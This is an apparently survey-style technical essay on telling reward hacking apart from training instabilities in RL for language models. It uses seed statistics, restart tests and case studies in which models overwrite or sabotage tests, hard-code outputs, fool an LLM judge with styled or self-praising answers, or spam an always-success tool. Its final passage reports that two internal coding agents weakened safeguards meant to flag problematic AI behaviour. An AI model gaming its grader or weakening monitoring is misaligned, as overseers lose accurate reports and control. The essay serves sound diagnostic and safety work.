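*MLToolBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave each trained agent ten attempts at every task. Repeating the attempts makes each agent's score more precise, but only another training run can show how different a newly trained agent would be.

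### How much the onset of hacking varies

The largest set of repeats comes from *SimHack*, in which Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 GRPO runs that trained Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B on LeetCode programming problems, with more than 19.3 million rollouts in total. The runs covered 33 recipes, each a combination of starting model, prompt order and training settings.

In 305 of the runs, the model could define its own run_tests() function, the same loophole Wong and colleagues used. In the other 20, the prompt showed example tests and passing them was enough for full reward, so the model could hard-code the expected outputs.

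Deng and colleagues define onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. In the test-overwriting runs, they also count failed attempts and correct solutions with sabotaged tests as hacks, so onset may not coincide with the jump in reward. If a run never reaches the threshold, they record its last step as the onset.

For their main comparison, Deng and colleagues trained the 4B model ten times with each of eight recipes. The ten runs of a recipe shared the same prompt order, but their onsets differed. To see how well a few real runs predict others, they repeatedly split each recipe's ten runs into two groups of five and compared the median onsets. The average error was 23.5%, ranging from zero for one recipe to 44.5% for the recipe that put the most hack-prone prompts last.

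If onsets follow a bell curve, an average error of 23.5% implies that the standard deviation across single runs is roughly 40% of the median onset. With a median onset at step 100, about one run in three would reach onset before step 60 or after step 140.

### Predicting onset with a simulator

SimHack is a simulator that predicts onset without training the target model. For each prompt, it stores the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and any other behaviour. Each simulated step has four parts.

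1. The simulator takes the prompts that the recipe schedules for that step.
2. It draws behaviours at random from their stored probabilities.
3. It scores each behaviour against the others for the same prompt, as GRPO does.
4. It changes the probabilities of correct solutions and hacks on every prompt, including prompts outside the batch.

Leaving out some smoothing over time, the last part changes the log-odds of a behaviour by

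ρ · (A · Δ + b)

where Δ is how far training has already moved those log-odds and ρ follows the learning rate. A and b depend on the behaviours just drawn. A strengthens or weakens a tendency that training has already created, while b can start a new one, so a successful hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on another.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6B model, which together took less computing time than three runs of the 4B model. They then measured how often the untrained 4B model hacked each problem and simulated each of the eight recipes 100 times. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, less than half the error of estimates from five real runs. The simulator also ranked the recipes better, with a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and observed onset, compared with 0.67.

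This doesn't mean that a simulation is better evidence than real training, because the real-run comparison uses two noisy medians of five runs each, while the simulator's median comes from 100 runs and adds little sampling noise. For an early warning, the step by which 20% of runs have reached onset, the two methods scored almost equally well, at 7.9% and 8.3% (lower is better).

The recipe with a lower learning rate also made both averages look better. Both methods had an error of exactly zero on it, probably because most of its runs never reached onset and were all assigned the last step as their value. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for five real runs.

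Repeated simulations of a recipe differ only in the behaviours drawn in the second part of each step. Their onsets vary about as much as those of real runs, and in broadly the same pattern, though the match is not exact in every setting. Chance differences in which behaviours appear early may therefore explain much of the variation between real runs.

With the same starting model, changing the learning rate, the number of rollouts per prompt or the prompt order also shifted the onset of hacking. More rollouts per prompt could make hacking start earlier, as expected for a rare exploit. Starting with easy problems led to earlier hacking than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for later, when few correct solutions compete with the exploit. Four prompt orders chosen with the simulator had onsets 96.6% later on average than four baseline orders.

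A repeat should therefore keep the recipe fixed. In many training programs, a new seed also reshuffles the prompts, so a difference in when the problem starts could come from the new order or from random sampling in the rollouts.

### Exploits that stay away and collapses that return

A repeat may show no hacking only because the run ended too early. Suppose hacking starts at a median of step 150, with a standard deviation of 60 steps, and every run stops at step 200. About 20% of runs would end before hacking started, even though they have the same flawed grader and would eventually have hacked. In other runs, the model may never find the exploit, or training may not reinforce it enough. Hacking emerged in all ten of Wong and colleagues' standard runs, but in only 60% of their runs on easier problems.

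The timing of a collapse can vary less across seeds than the timing of an exploit. Song and colleagues repeated their stale-sample runs with three seeds at each of four learning rates, and at each rate all three runs collapsed at the same recorded point. By the rule of thumb, a failure this regular would look like an exploit. Other instabilities do appear random, such as the extreme gradient spikes that Kulkarni and colleagues saw in only a few of their runs.

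How much an event's timing varies between seeds seems to depend more on how many random draws influence it than on whether it is an exploit. If rare exploits turn up at a constant average rate, the wait for the tenth one has a standard deviation of 1/√10, or 32%, of its mean. A steady bias acts on every batch, so random differences between responses largely average out. Song and colleagues used 65,536 responses in 32 updates, and averaging over that many independent responses reduces random error to 0.4% of its size for a single response. Real training doesn't fit these assumptions exactly, but this would explain why a bias can ruin three runs at about the same time while a rare exploit takes over at very different times.

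By the same reasoning, an exploit that is common from the start should recur reliably across seeds. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) reports one that did. In this study, 32-billion-parameter models were trained to write programs, and in some runs the grader used only tests with inputs under 1,000 characters. Slow programs could pass these tests and then run out of time or memory on larger ones. On hard problems, the share of such failures averaged 17.3% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. With the full tests, it was 8.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. The effect of the weaker grader was much larger than the variation between runs.

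### Ordinary differences between runs

Healthy runs also differ between seeds, and a reader needs to know by how much before treating a change as meaningful. Besides the three studies already mentioned, which trained agents, coding models and screen-reading models, two others repeated GRPO runs on mathematics. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) averages six benchmarks, and *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) tests Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME competition problems. Each row below comes from three seeds per setting. The figures for the two mathematics studies and *WinDOM* were calculated from their published scores or ranges.

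| Study | Measure | Standard deviation between seeds, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| *WinDOM* | Accuracy on three sets of screen tasks | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| *Bringing Value Models Back* | Average of six mathematics benchmarks | 0.4 |
| *Bringing Value Models Back* | AIME 2024 alone | 1.2 |
| *When Correct Solutions Repeat* | AIME problems solved in one attempt | 0.6 |
| *When Correct Solutions Repeat* | AIME problems solved at least once in 256 attempts | 2.3 |
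| Yu and colleagues | Success of a 35B agent on machine-learning tasks | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Programming problems solved, 32B model | 0.5 or less |
| Zheng and colleagues | Programming problems solved, 7B model | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Hard problems with a wrong answer or crash, 32B model, full tests | 3.3 |

A standard deviation of about one point is therefore ordinary for overall accuracy, though single benchmarks and kinds of failure can vary more. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Two runs of the same recipe would then differ by at least 2 points about 16% of the time. For this reason, Verma rejects both a 2-point accuracy gain and a claim of stability when they rest on a single seed. These figures describe variation between trained models at fixed checks, not step-to-step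 noise in a reward curve, but a 30-point jump is far larger than either.

Three seeds give only a rough estimate of the noise. If three runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is about 0.5 to 6.3 points. Two runs can be misleading. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model three times on Greek examples, without reinforcement learning, and the runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. Someone who had seen only the first and third runs would have estimated the noise at a fraction of a point.

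They also give a formula for the number of runs needed to compare two recipes. To have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, each recipe needs about

n = 2 · (3.24 · σ / Δ)²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. Detecting a 2-point difference takes six runs per recipe if σ is 1 point and about 100 if σ is 4.4 points, as in their Greek runs.

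Some effects change direction from one seed to the next. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. To measure how much the decision depended on the content of the model's reasoning, they compared cutting the reasoning in half with replacing it with filler. A positive gap means that the model kept its original decision more often with half its reasoning than with filler. Three seeds with the same reward gave gaps of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110.

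Mendi and Bent found each of these three gaps statistically significant when they tested it over the individual examples. Such a test shows that the result holds for one trained model, but not that training would produce it again. They conclude that the training run, rather than the test example, is the unit of evidence when comparing rewards. Similarly, thousands of rollouts from one run can establish that a jump occurred in that run, but not that it would occur in another.

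### How many repeats are enough?

If an event occurs in a share q of runs, the chance that it appears in none of n independent repeats is (1 − q)ⁿ. For an event that occurs in 30% of runs, the chance that it appears in none of three repeats is 0.7³, or 34%. It takes nine repeats to have at least a 95% chance of seeing it.

| Share of runs with the event | Chance that three repeats all miss it | Repeats for a 95% chance of seeing it |
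|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 29 |
| 30% | 34% | 9 |
| 60% | 6% | 4 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 2 |

Three repeats without the event are thus poor evidence that the first run was a fluke. At the 95% confidence level, they rule out only events that occur in more than 63% of runs. Three repeats that all show the event also leave its rate uncertain, because they are compatible with any rate above 37%. The original run shouldn't count towards either total, because the event was the reason developers investigated it.

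Even a well-measured recurrence rate may not identify the cause. The useful quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if one explanation is true divided by its probability if the other is true. Suppose an exploit would recur in 90% of repeats and a systematic instability in 80%. Three recurrences out of three then give a ratio of

0.9³ / 0.8³ = 0.729 / 0.512 ≈ 1.4

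in favour of the exploit. Someone who began with even odds should now put the probability of an exploit at 59%, which is hardly worth three training runs.

The rule of thumb works only if instabilities are rare accidents. If an instability would recur in just 10% of repeats, the same three recurrences give a ratio of 729. But developers seldom know in advance which kind of instability they might have. If half are systematic and half are accidents, the ratio falls to about 2.8. Recurrence mainly rules out accidents, so both exploits and systematic instabilities remain possible.

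### Using the timing and content of repeats

The timing of the change in each repeat can be much more informative. Suppose reward changes abruptly at step 320, and in three repeats it changes within 16 steps of that point. If exploit onsets have a median of 320 and a standard deviation of 40%, each repeat has about a 10% chance of falling in that window, and all three do so about 0.1% of the time. If a systematic collapse falls in the window 80% of the time, all three do so 51% of the time. The observed timing is therefore about 500 times more likely under a systematic collapse than under an exploit.

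That figure depends heavily on the assumed spread. SimHack's easy-first recipe had much more regular onsets, with an implied standard deviation of about 15%. Using that spread would reduce the ratio to about 30. An exploit that is common from the start could have even more regular onsets. Widely scattered onsets are weaker evidence, because both rare exploits and accidental instabilities can produce them.

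Repeats can also agree closely because of something they share, such as a settings change at a fixed step or an unusual batch of prompts. Repeating the run with the prompts in a different order helps tell these two causes apart, because an event caused by a particular batch should move with that batch, while one caused by a scheduled change should stay at the same step.

Examining the responses can separate the causes with fewer runs. Suppose that after the jump in a repeat, most responses earn full reward but fail a separate set of tests. If an exploit would produce this pattern 90% of the time and an instability 1% of the time, a single repeat gives a likelihood ratio of 90 in favor of an exploit, compared with 1.1 from recurrence alone, using the earlier figures of 90% and 80%. The percentages are illustrative, but the contrast is large because a working optimizer can spread a trick that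 fools the grader, while a failing one is not especially likely to produce it.

Comparing outputs across repeated runs is most useful when a collapsed run also contains an exploit. If reward collapses in every repeat but the exploit appears in only one, the exploit isn't necessary for the collapse. Different runs may learn different versions of an exploit, so behaviours that use the same flaw should be counted together. Otherwise, a recurring exploit would look like several unrelated events.

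## Which tests separate an exploit from an instability?

Logged signals and repeated runs often leave several causes possible. To narrow them down, developers need tests that would give different results for an exploit and an instability. The easiest is to read responses from before and after the event. Developers can then regrade them by an independent method and compare the probabilities that the training and inference engines assign to them. The most demanding test is to restart training from a checkpoint before the event and change one thing.

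The table shows what each cause predicts, assuming that the exploit made reward jump and the instabilities made it collapse.

| Test | Exploit | Engine mismatch | Staleness | Learning rate too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read responses | Many high-scoring responses share a trick | No trick; the text may deteriorate | No trick; the text may deteriorate | No trick; the text may deteriorate |
| Regrade independently | New score is well below the reward | Both scores fall together | Both scores fall together | Both scores fall together |
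| Compare engines under the same weights | Small, steady gap | Large or growing gap | Small, steady gap | An existing gap may widen |
| Restart with the loophole closed | Jump disappears | Collapse returns | Collapse returns | Collapse returns |
| Restart with matched engines | Jump returns | Collapse disappears | Collapse returns | Collapse usually returns |
| Restart without staleness | Jump returns | Collapse returns | Collapse disappears | Collapse usually returns |
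| Restart with a lower learning rate | Jump comes later | Collapse comes later or disappears | Collapse comes later or disappears | Collapse comes later or disappears |

### Tests on saved responses

Reading responses works best when earlier and later ones are shuffled together, so that the reader doesn't know which is which. If half the later responses use an exploit, a random sample of ten will almost certainly include an example. If only 1% use it, the reader needs about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing one. When reward has fallen, the earlier responses matter more, because the fall may have come from someone fixing the grader after an exploit had spread.

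An exploit found in the responses may be too rare, or bring too little reward, to explain the curve. Regrading the responses with a different method shows how much of the reward came from the exploit, provided the new method doesn't share the old grader's weaknesses. Suitable methods include hidden tests, searching for the known answer and human marking.

*CodeScaler* (2026) used this check in a run where a reward model, rather than a set of tests, scored the programs. The average score rose from 1.73 to 8.82 in 200 steps. The paper reports no sign of reward hacking in that rise, but an exploit would raise the score too. Better evidence came from extending the run from 250 to 650 steps and measuring every 50 steps how often the model's first attempt solved a problem. That rate rose along with the reward model's score, which is evidence against an exploit that replaces correct work, but not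 against a small one that grows alongside real progress.

If two graders disagree, at least one is wrong, but the model hasn't necessarily exploited anything. A broken sandbox can misgrade programs regardless of their content, whereas errors caused by an exploit should cluster in responses that use it.

To compare probabilities, developers run the same responses through both engines. If the samples are stale, the gap between the current model and the sampler has two parts:

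log π_train,new − log π_infer,old = (log π_train,new − log π_train,old) + (log π_train,old − log π_infer,old)

The first bracket measures staleness, and the second measures engine mismatch. Separating them requires both the older and the current weights. If the total gap for a token is 0.50 and the engines differ by 0.02 under the old weights, staleness accounts for the other 0.48. A large gap still doesn't prove that the mismatch caused the collapse, because the gap can also grow as a model deteriorates. Measuring it at several checkpoints shows whether it began to grow before reward fell.

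### Restarting with one change

A restart that tests a change needs a control, which is another restart from the same checkpoint with nothing changed. Without one, a developer can't tell whether the change or the restart itself made the event disappear. If all three unchanged restarts show the event and none of the three changed ones do, chance alone would produce that split one time in 20. With one restart of each kind, chance would produce the equivalent split half the time.

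The checkpoint also has to come from well before the event. Exploits spread slowly while they are rare, so if the steep part of a jump lasted 20 steps, a checkpoint from 100 steps earlier might already produce the exploit in about one response in a thousand. For a collapse, a late checkpoint may already be damaged, and matching the engines from then on may not repair it.

Lowering the learning rate is easy but gives weak evidence, because it delays both exploits and collapses. At a tenth of the rate, an event at step 100 would move to about step 1,000, whether an exploit or stale samples caused it. A developer who stopped at step 400 would see a run that looked healthy in either case.

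Continuing the slower run until its learning rates sum to the original run's total accounts for the delay expected from smaller steps. If the event still doesn't occur, the smaller steps may have made the run stable, as they did for Song and colleagues just below their stability boundary, or the model may not have found the exploit this time.

Developers often change other settings along with the learning rate. Verma trained a model to fix bugs in real software. The fifth run, with a constant learning rate, collapsed around steps 18 to 22, while the sixth, with a decaying rate, was stable to step 146. Verma credits the decay, but the sixth run also had a lower learning rate, a stronger KL penalty and stronger control of clipping. The comparison shows that the combination worked, but not which changes were necessary.

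Removing staleness is more informative than lowering the learning rate. The developer gives the sampler new weights before every update and keeps the grader and learning rate the same. A collapse caused by stale samples should then disappear, but an exploit should still spread because fresh samples contain it too. As a hypothetical example, if this change stops 90% of collapses caused by staleness and 20% of events with other causes, it is 4.5 times as likely to work when staleness is the cause. If a lower learning rate stops 90% of the first group and 80% of the second in a run of fixed length, the ratio is only 1.1.

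Closing the loophole also separates an exploit from an instability well, for a similar reason. It removes the exploit's extra reward but doesn't change the engines, the age of the samples or the step size. The developer has to either know what the loophole is or replace the whole grader. A stricter grader may also give every response in most groups a zero, so a collapse could disappear because training has nearly stopped. The share of groups with mixed rewards shows whether this has happened.

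### A jump in one run out of 16

In *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026), Su describes a jump discovered by accident. Su was comparing four ways of mixing rewards on each of four models, for a total of 16 GRPO runs. Some of the reward came from HotpotQA, whose questions often require combining several facts. GPT-4o compared each answer with the known one and gave 1 if it was correct and 0 otherwise. GPT-4o also judged the models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions not used for training.

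One run, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, stayed near 5% on SimpleQA for about 400 steps, then rose to about 95% within a few hundred more. Its HotpotQA score rose from about 30% to 95% over the same period. None of the other 15 runs jumped, so a general change in the judge or the evaluation software is unlikely. Memorized training answers can't fully explain the jump, because the model wasn't trained on SimpleQA. The model could still have either become better at answering questions or found an exploit.

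Su checked for real improvement by searching each response for the reference answer or its significant words, using a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions.

| Model | Judged correct | Contained the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA only | 31.3% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, 45% HotpotQA | 4.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA only | 4.0% | 4.0% |

The model that jumped gave the reference answer no more often than the base model, so it had not learned more of the facts that SimpleQA tests. GPT-4o accepted 47 of its 150 responses, but 40 of those did not contain the reference answer. A word search can miss a correct answer that is worded differently, but such misses are too rare to account for all 40. For the other models in the table, at most a third of the accepted answers lacked the reference, which would be about 16 out of 47. The search does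 not explain why the judge accepted the wrong answers.

To test whether GPT-4o was grading at random, Su had it grade the same responses five more times. The scores were between 32% and 34%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, and at least 95% of responses got the same grade all five times. This ruled out random grading errors as the explanation, but it couldn't show what GPT-4o was responding to.

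The style of this run's responses may have influenced the judge. On HotpotQA, 59% of them contained headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and about 55% had an invented "Key context" section, compared with at most 13% elsewhere. They also used more bold text and bullet points and were much longer. To test the effect of style, Su asked GPT-4o to add structure to each model's responses without changing the answers, then had the same judge grade them again. Su repeated the test using a newer model, labelled GPT-5 (o3), to reformat the responses. The table shows the change in score in percentage points.

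| Model | SimpleQA, GPT-4o | HotpotQA, GPT-4o | SimpleQA, GPT-5 | HotpotQA, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | +12.0 | +7.3 | +14.7 | +12.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, 45% HotpotQA | +12.0 | +12.7 | +17.3 | +15.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA only | +10.0 | −4.0 | −1.3 | −5.3 |

Reformatting raised the other models' scores in all four tests. In three of them, it slightly lowered the score of the model whose score had jumped, as expected if that model already wrote in a style the judge favoured. In the fourth, SimpleQA with GPT-4o, its score rose by 10 points, nearly as much as the others' scores did.

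The test is good evidence that presentation affects the judge, but the reformatting model may have corrected some answers despite its instructions. A second search for the reference answers could have revealed this. Reformatting also closed only part of the gap, raising the base model's SimpleQA score by at most 14.7 points when the jumped model was 26 points ahead. The invented context, which is content as well as formatting, may account for some of the remaining difference. Stripping the headings and context from the jumped model's responses would have tested this more directly.

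The 95% on the training curve is also far above the 31.3% in the fixed sample. Chance can't explain the gap, because a score of 31.3% on 150 questions has a standard deviation of about 4 points. Su took the fixed sample at the end of training and calls it the cleaner snapshot, but doesn't explain the difference. The curve may have peaked at an earlier checkpoint, after which the exploit became less common or less effective. The two evaluations may also have generated or graded responses differently. HotpotQA has the same discrepancy, with 95% on the curve and 50.7% in the fixed sample. Su's tests therefore establish that the final model's score was inflated, but the cause of the jump near step 400 is only inferred. Regrading responses saved just before and just after the jump would have tested that inference directly.

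Su then replaced the judge, which had used a long prompt with worked examples and some randomness in its output. The new judge has a five-line prompt, checks only whether two answers mean the same thing, and runs with the randomness turned off. Su has since trained many more models with it and has not observed reward hacking again.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. Of the 16 original runs, 12 used the old HotpotQA judge, and one of those jumped. If the true rate with that judge was one in 12, it would take 35 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one jump, so we would need 35 later runs without a jump to rule out chance at that level. The post doesn't give the number of later runs or report repeating the original run with either judge. The new judge also scores both training and evaluation, so an exploit that fooled it gradually could look like progress.

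Su did not compare engine probabilities or restart the run, so no test directly ruled out an instability. But an instability is unlikely to produce a consistent style that the judge rewards even when the answer is wrong.

### The same tests on a collapse

The following invented run shows how the results would differ for an instability. A small model trains on mathematics problems with a grader that checks the final answer. The reward reaches 0.87, starts falling at step 300 and drops to 0.40 by step 650.

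The developer reads 100 responses from step 250 and 100 from step 650. The earlier ones contain ordinary solutions and no shared trick, which makes it unlikely that an exploit had kept the reward high. The later ones contain more wrong steps and some garbled text. A second grader gives the two sets average scores of 0.86 and 0.41, so the original grader was right both times and the model got worse. Staleness, engine mismatch and a high learning rate remain possible causes.

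The average gap between the two engines' log-probabilities under the same weights has grown from 0.004 to 0.03. This suggests engine mismatch, but the decline could also have caused the larger gap. The developer therefore restarts from step 200 and trains to step 700, three times for each setting.

| Restart | Reward at step 700 |
|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 0.41, 0.38, 0.44 |
| Second grader used for training | 0.40, 0.43, 0.37 |
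| Staleness removed | 0.43, 0.39, 0.40 |
| Learning rate cut to a tenth | 0.85, 0.86, 0.85 |
| Matched engines | 0.92, 0.93, 0.92 |

The restarts at a tenth of the learning rate did not collapse, but they may not have run long enough to do so. Their 500 steps add up to only 50 at the full rate, and the original run was still healthy 50 steps after the checkpoint. At the full learning rate, matching the engines prevented the collapse, while removing staleness and changing the grader did not. The developer can conclude that the collapse depends on engine mismatch, though a high learning rate may have made the model more sensitive to it.

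*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* gives a real example of the decisive restart, swapping vLLM for the matched engine VeXact in GRPO runs. The swap was more informative than the usual curves in those runs, because reward began to fall well before the gradient norm spiked when probabilities were recomputed, and fell without a comparable spike in the loss when they were passed through.

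### When a run has both problems

In some runs, the model exploits a loophole and training also collapses. If engine mismatch is the suspected cause of the collapse, restarting the run with all four combinations of loophole (open or closed) and engines (matched or mismatched) can show how the two problems are related.

| When the collapse occurs | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Whenever the loophole is open, with either engine setting | The exploit leads to the collapse |
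| Whenever the engines are mismatched, with the loophole open or closed | The mismatch causes the collapse, and the exploit is incidental |
| Only with an open loophole and mismatched engines | The collapse needs both, so either fix prevents it |
| With an open loophole, mismatched engines or both | Either problem is enough, so the run needs both fixes |

Developers usually have only part of this evidence. Verma trained a search agent on a weighted sum of five components: correctness, support from the retrieved text, and penalties for cost, repeated searches and malformed tool calls. At step 500, accuracy on held-out questions was about 26.8%. By step 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50, but accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. Around step 1,302, the responses became so long that many were cut off, and the training reward collapsed.

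Verma first suspected the length limit and doubled it, but the collapse returned at step 1,416, so a tight limit was not the root cause. Verma blames the structure of the reward, which gave credit for searches that looked diligent even when the answer was wrong. Doubling the limit couldn't confirm this explanation, because a collapse caused by instability would probably have returned too.

Changing the reward gave better evidence. Verma measured correctness with F1, a score from 0 to 1 for the overlap between the agent's answer and the right one, and used

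reward = F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · (sum of the other components)

where σ(F1) = 1/(1 + e^(−F1)). An entirely wrong answer now earned nothing for good search habits, while a fully correct one earned 73% of their usual value. Verma reports that the hacking stopped. This supports an exploit as the cause of the falling accuracy, but it is less clear whether the later collapse was a separate instability or the exploit's final stage.

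An exploit can also look like a collapse even though the optimizer is working. *Learning to Present* (2026) trained an agent to make slide presentations with a set of tools. One tool reviewed the slides and always reported success, which earned a bonus of 0.01. The agent ended up calling almost nothing else, and could collect a total of 0.35 without making good slides. Average reward rose from −0.93 around steps 100 to 149 to about −0.1 after step 400, because doing nothing useful scored better than trying and failing. The paper calls this mode collapse, meaning that the agent's behaviour had narrowed to one action, but the optimizer was still reinforcing the highest-scoring behaviour it had found. The paper lists the missing KL penalty as another cause, but recommends penalizing calls to such tools or reducing the reward with each use, which would close the loophole.

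In on-policy distillation, a student model writes the responses and a teacher model scores them. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a case in which a faulty reward led to a collapse. The researchers sorted the student's responses from before training into ten groups by the teacher's score, and checked each group for correctness, length and repetition. In the setting that later collapsed, the teacher gave high scores to rare, defective responses, which training then made common. The student recovered when the researchers excluded such responses from the updates, and the collapse never happened when they started from a student with cleaner responses. Both changes removed the responses the teacher misjudged without changing how it scored, so they are good evidence that the scores were at fault. Developers can also do this sorting before training starts, when it takes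 very little compute.

Closing a loophole sometimes works in one run and fails in another. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) aimed to shorten a model's reasoning, using a reward that included a bonus for short correct answers. If the reward also penalizes long wrong answers, a model that is going to fail can gain by giving up early. The paper counted a run as collapsed if its reasoning fell below 500 tokens on MATH-500 and its accuracy stayed at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps. All three penalty weights led to collapse, even the smallest, 0.01.

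They conclude that the penalty itself, rather than its size, causes the instability. But a run without the penalty also collapsed when it started from a different initialization, which a single successful restart would not have revealed. The penalty can't be the only cause, and the remaining bonus for short answers is one candidate.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes an instability that the developers solved by changing the training data and an exploit that they countered by changing the grader. The model learns to predict how software environments will respond to an agent's actions. Training collapsed quickly when the developers cut each long interaction into several examples, because those examples shared most of their text. Using only one example from each interaction solved this. The model also exploited its AI judge by praising itself, so the developers based part of the reward on fixed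 rules, which the judge's biases could not affect.

### How laboratories investigate such events

Anthropic relies heavily on reading responses, and uses AI to do it at scale. Liu and Hu (2026) compiled the information on reward hacking in 13 of the company's model cards, which are its public reports on new models. They describe an automated classifier for Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, as the starting point. Since then, Anthropic has generally used its best current model to monitor the next model's attempts during reinforcement learning. This can reveal an exploit while it is still too rare to move the reward curve. It is less suited to detecting engine mismatch, because the text of a response doesn't show whether two engines assign it different probabilities.

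For smaller teams, Verma recommends automatic rules that combine several signals. Low entropy alone triggers a warning and saves a checkpoint. If reward also varies little and performance on held-out problems isn't improving, the run stops. The extra checkpoint gives developers a starting point much closer to the event than a fixed schedule might.

After a failure, Verma records the one setting that changed since the previous run, which signal moved first and at what step, the suspected cause, the fix and its result. The record also includes software versions and the exact prompt format. Before blaming the learning algorithm, Verma checks the data, reward, evaluation, training software, hardware and settings, in that order. A training reward that rises as held-out accuracy falls suggests a problem with the reward, while a crash at the first step usually suggests a bad setting. Verma doesn't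 always follow these checks with a controlled test. After an early collapse in the bug-fixing runs, Verma changed both the clipping and the KL penalty, and describes the result as a bundle of fixes rather than a controlled experiment.

OpenAI now assigns some of this work to AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, estimates how often its coding agents complete research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), between August 1 and October 18 the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs and serves models.

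An agent can notice that reward has collapsed without establishing why, so the 79% is not a rate of correct diagnoses. The lower figure also matters because matching the engines often means changing inference code. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' success rate doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. OpenAI cautions that part of this increase may come from changes in what researchers assigned to agents.

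Using agents as monitors also creates a risk that they will weaken the monitoring itself. EconoTimes reports that, according to OpenAI's incident report of October 20, two of the company's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. An agent that watches training runs should therefore not have permission to change the monitoring system or the saved responses that people would need to check its diagnosis.
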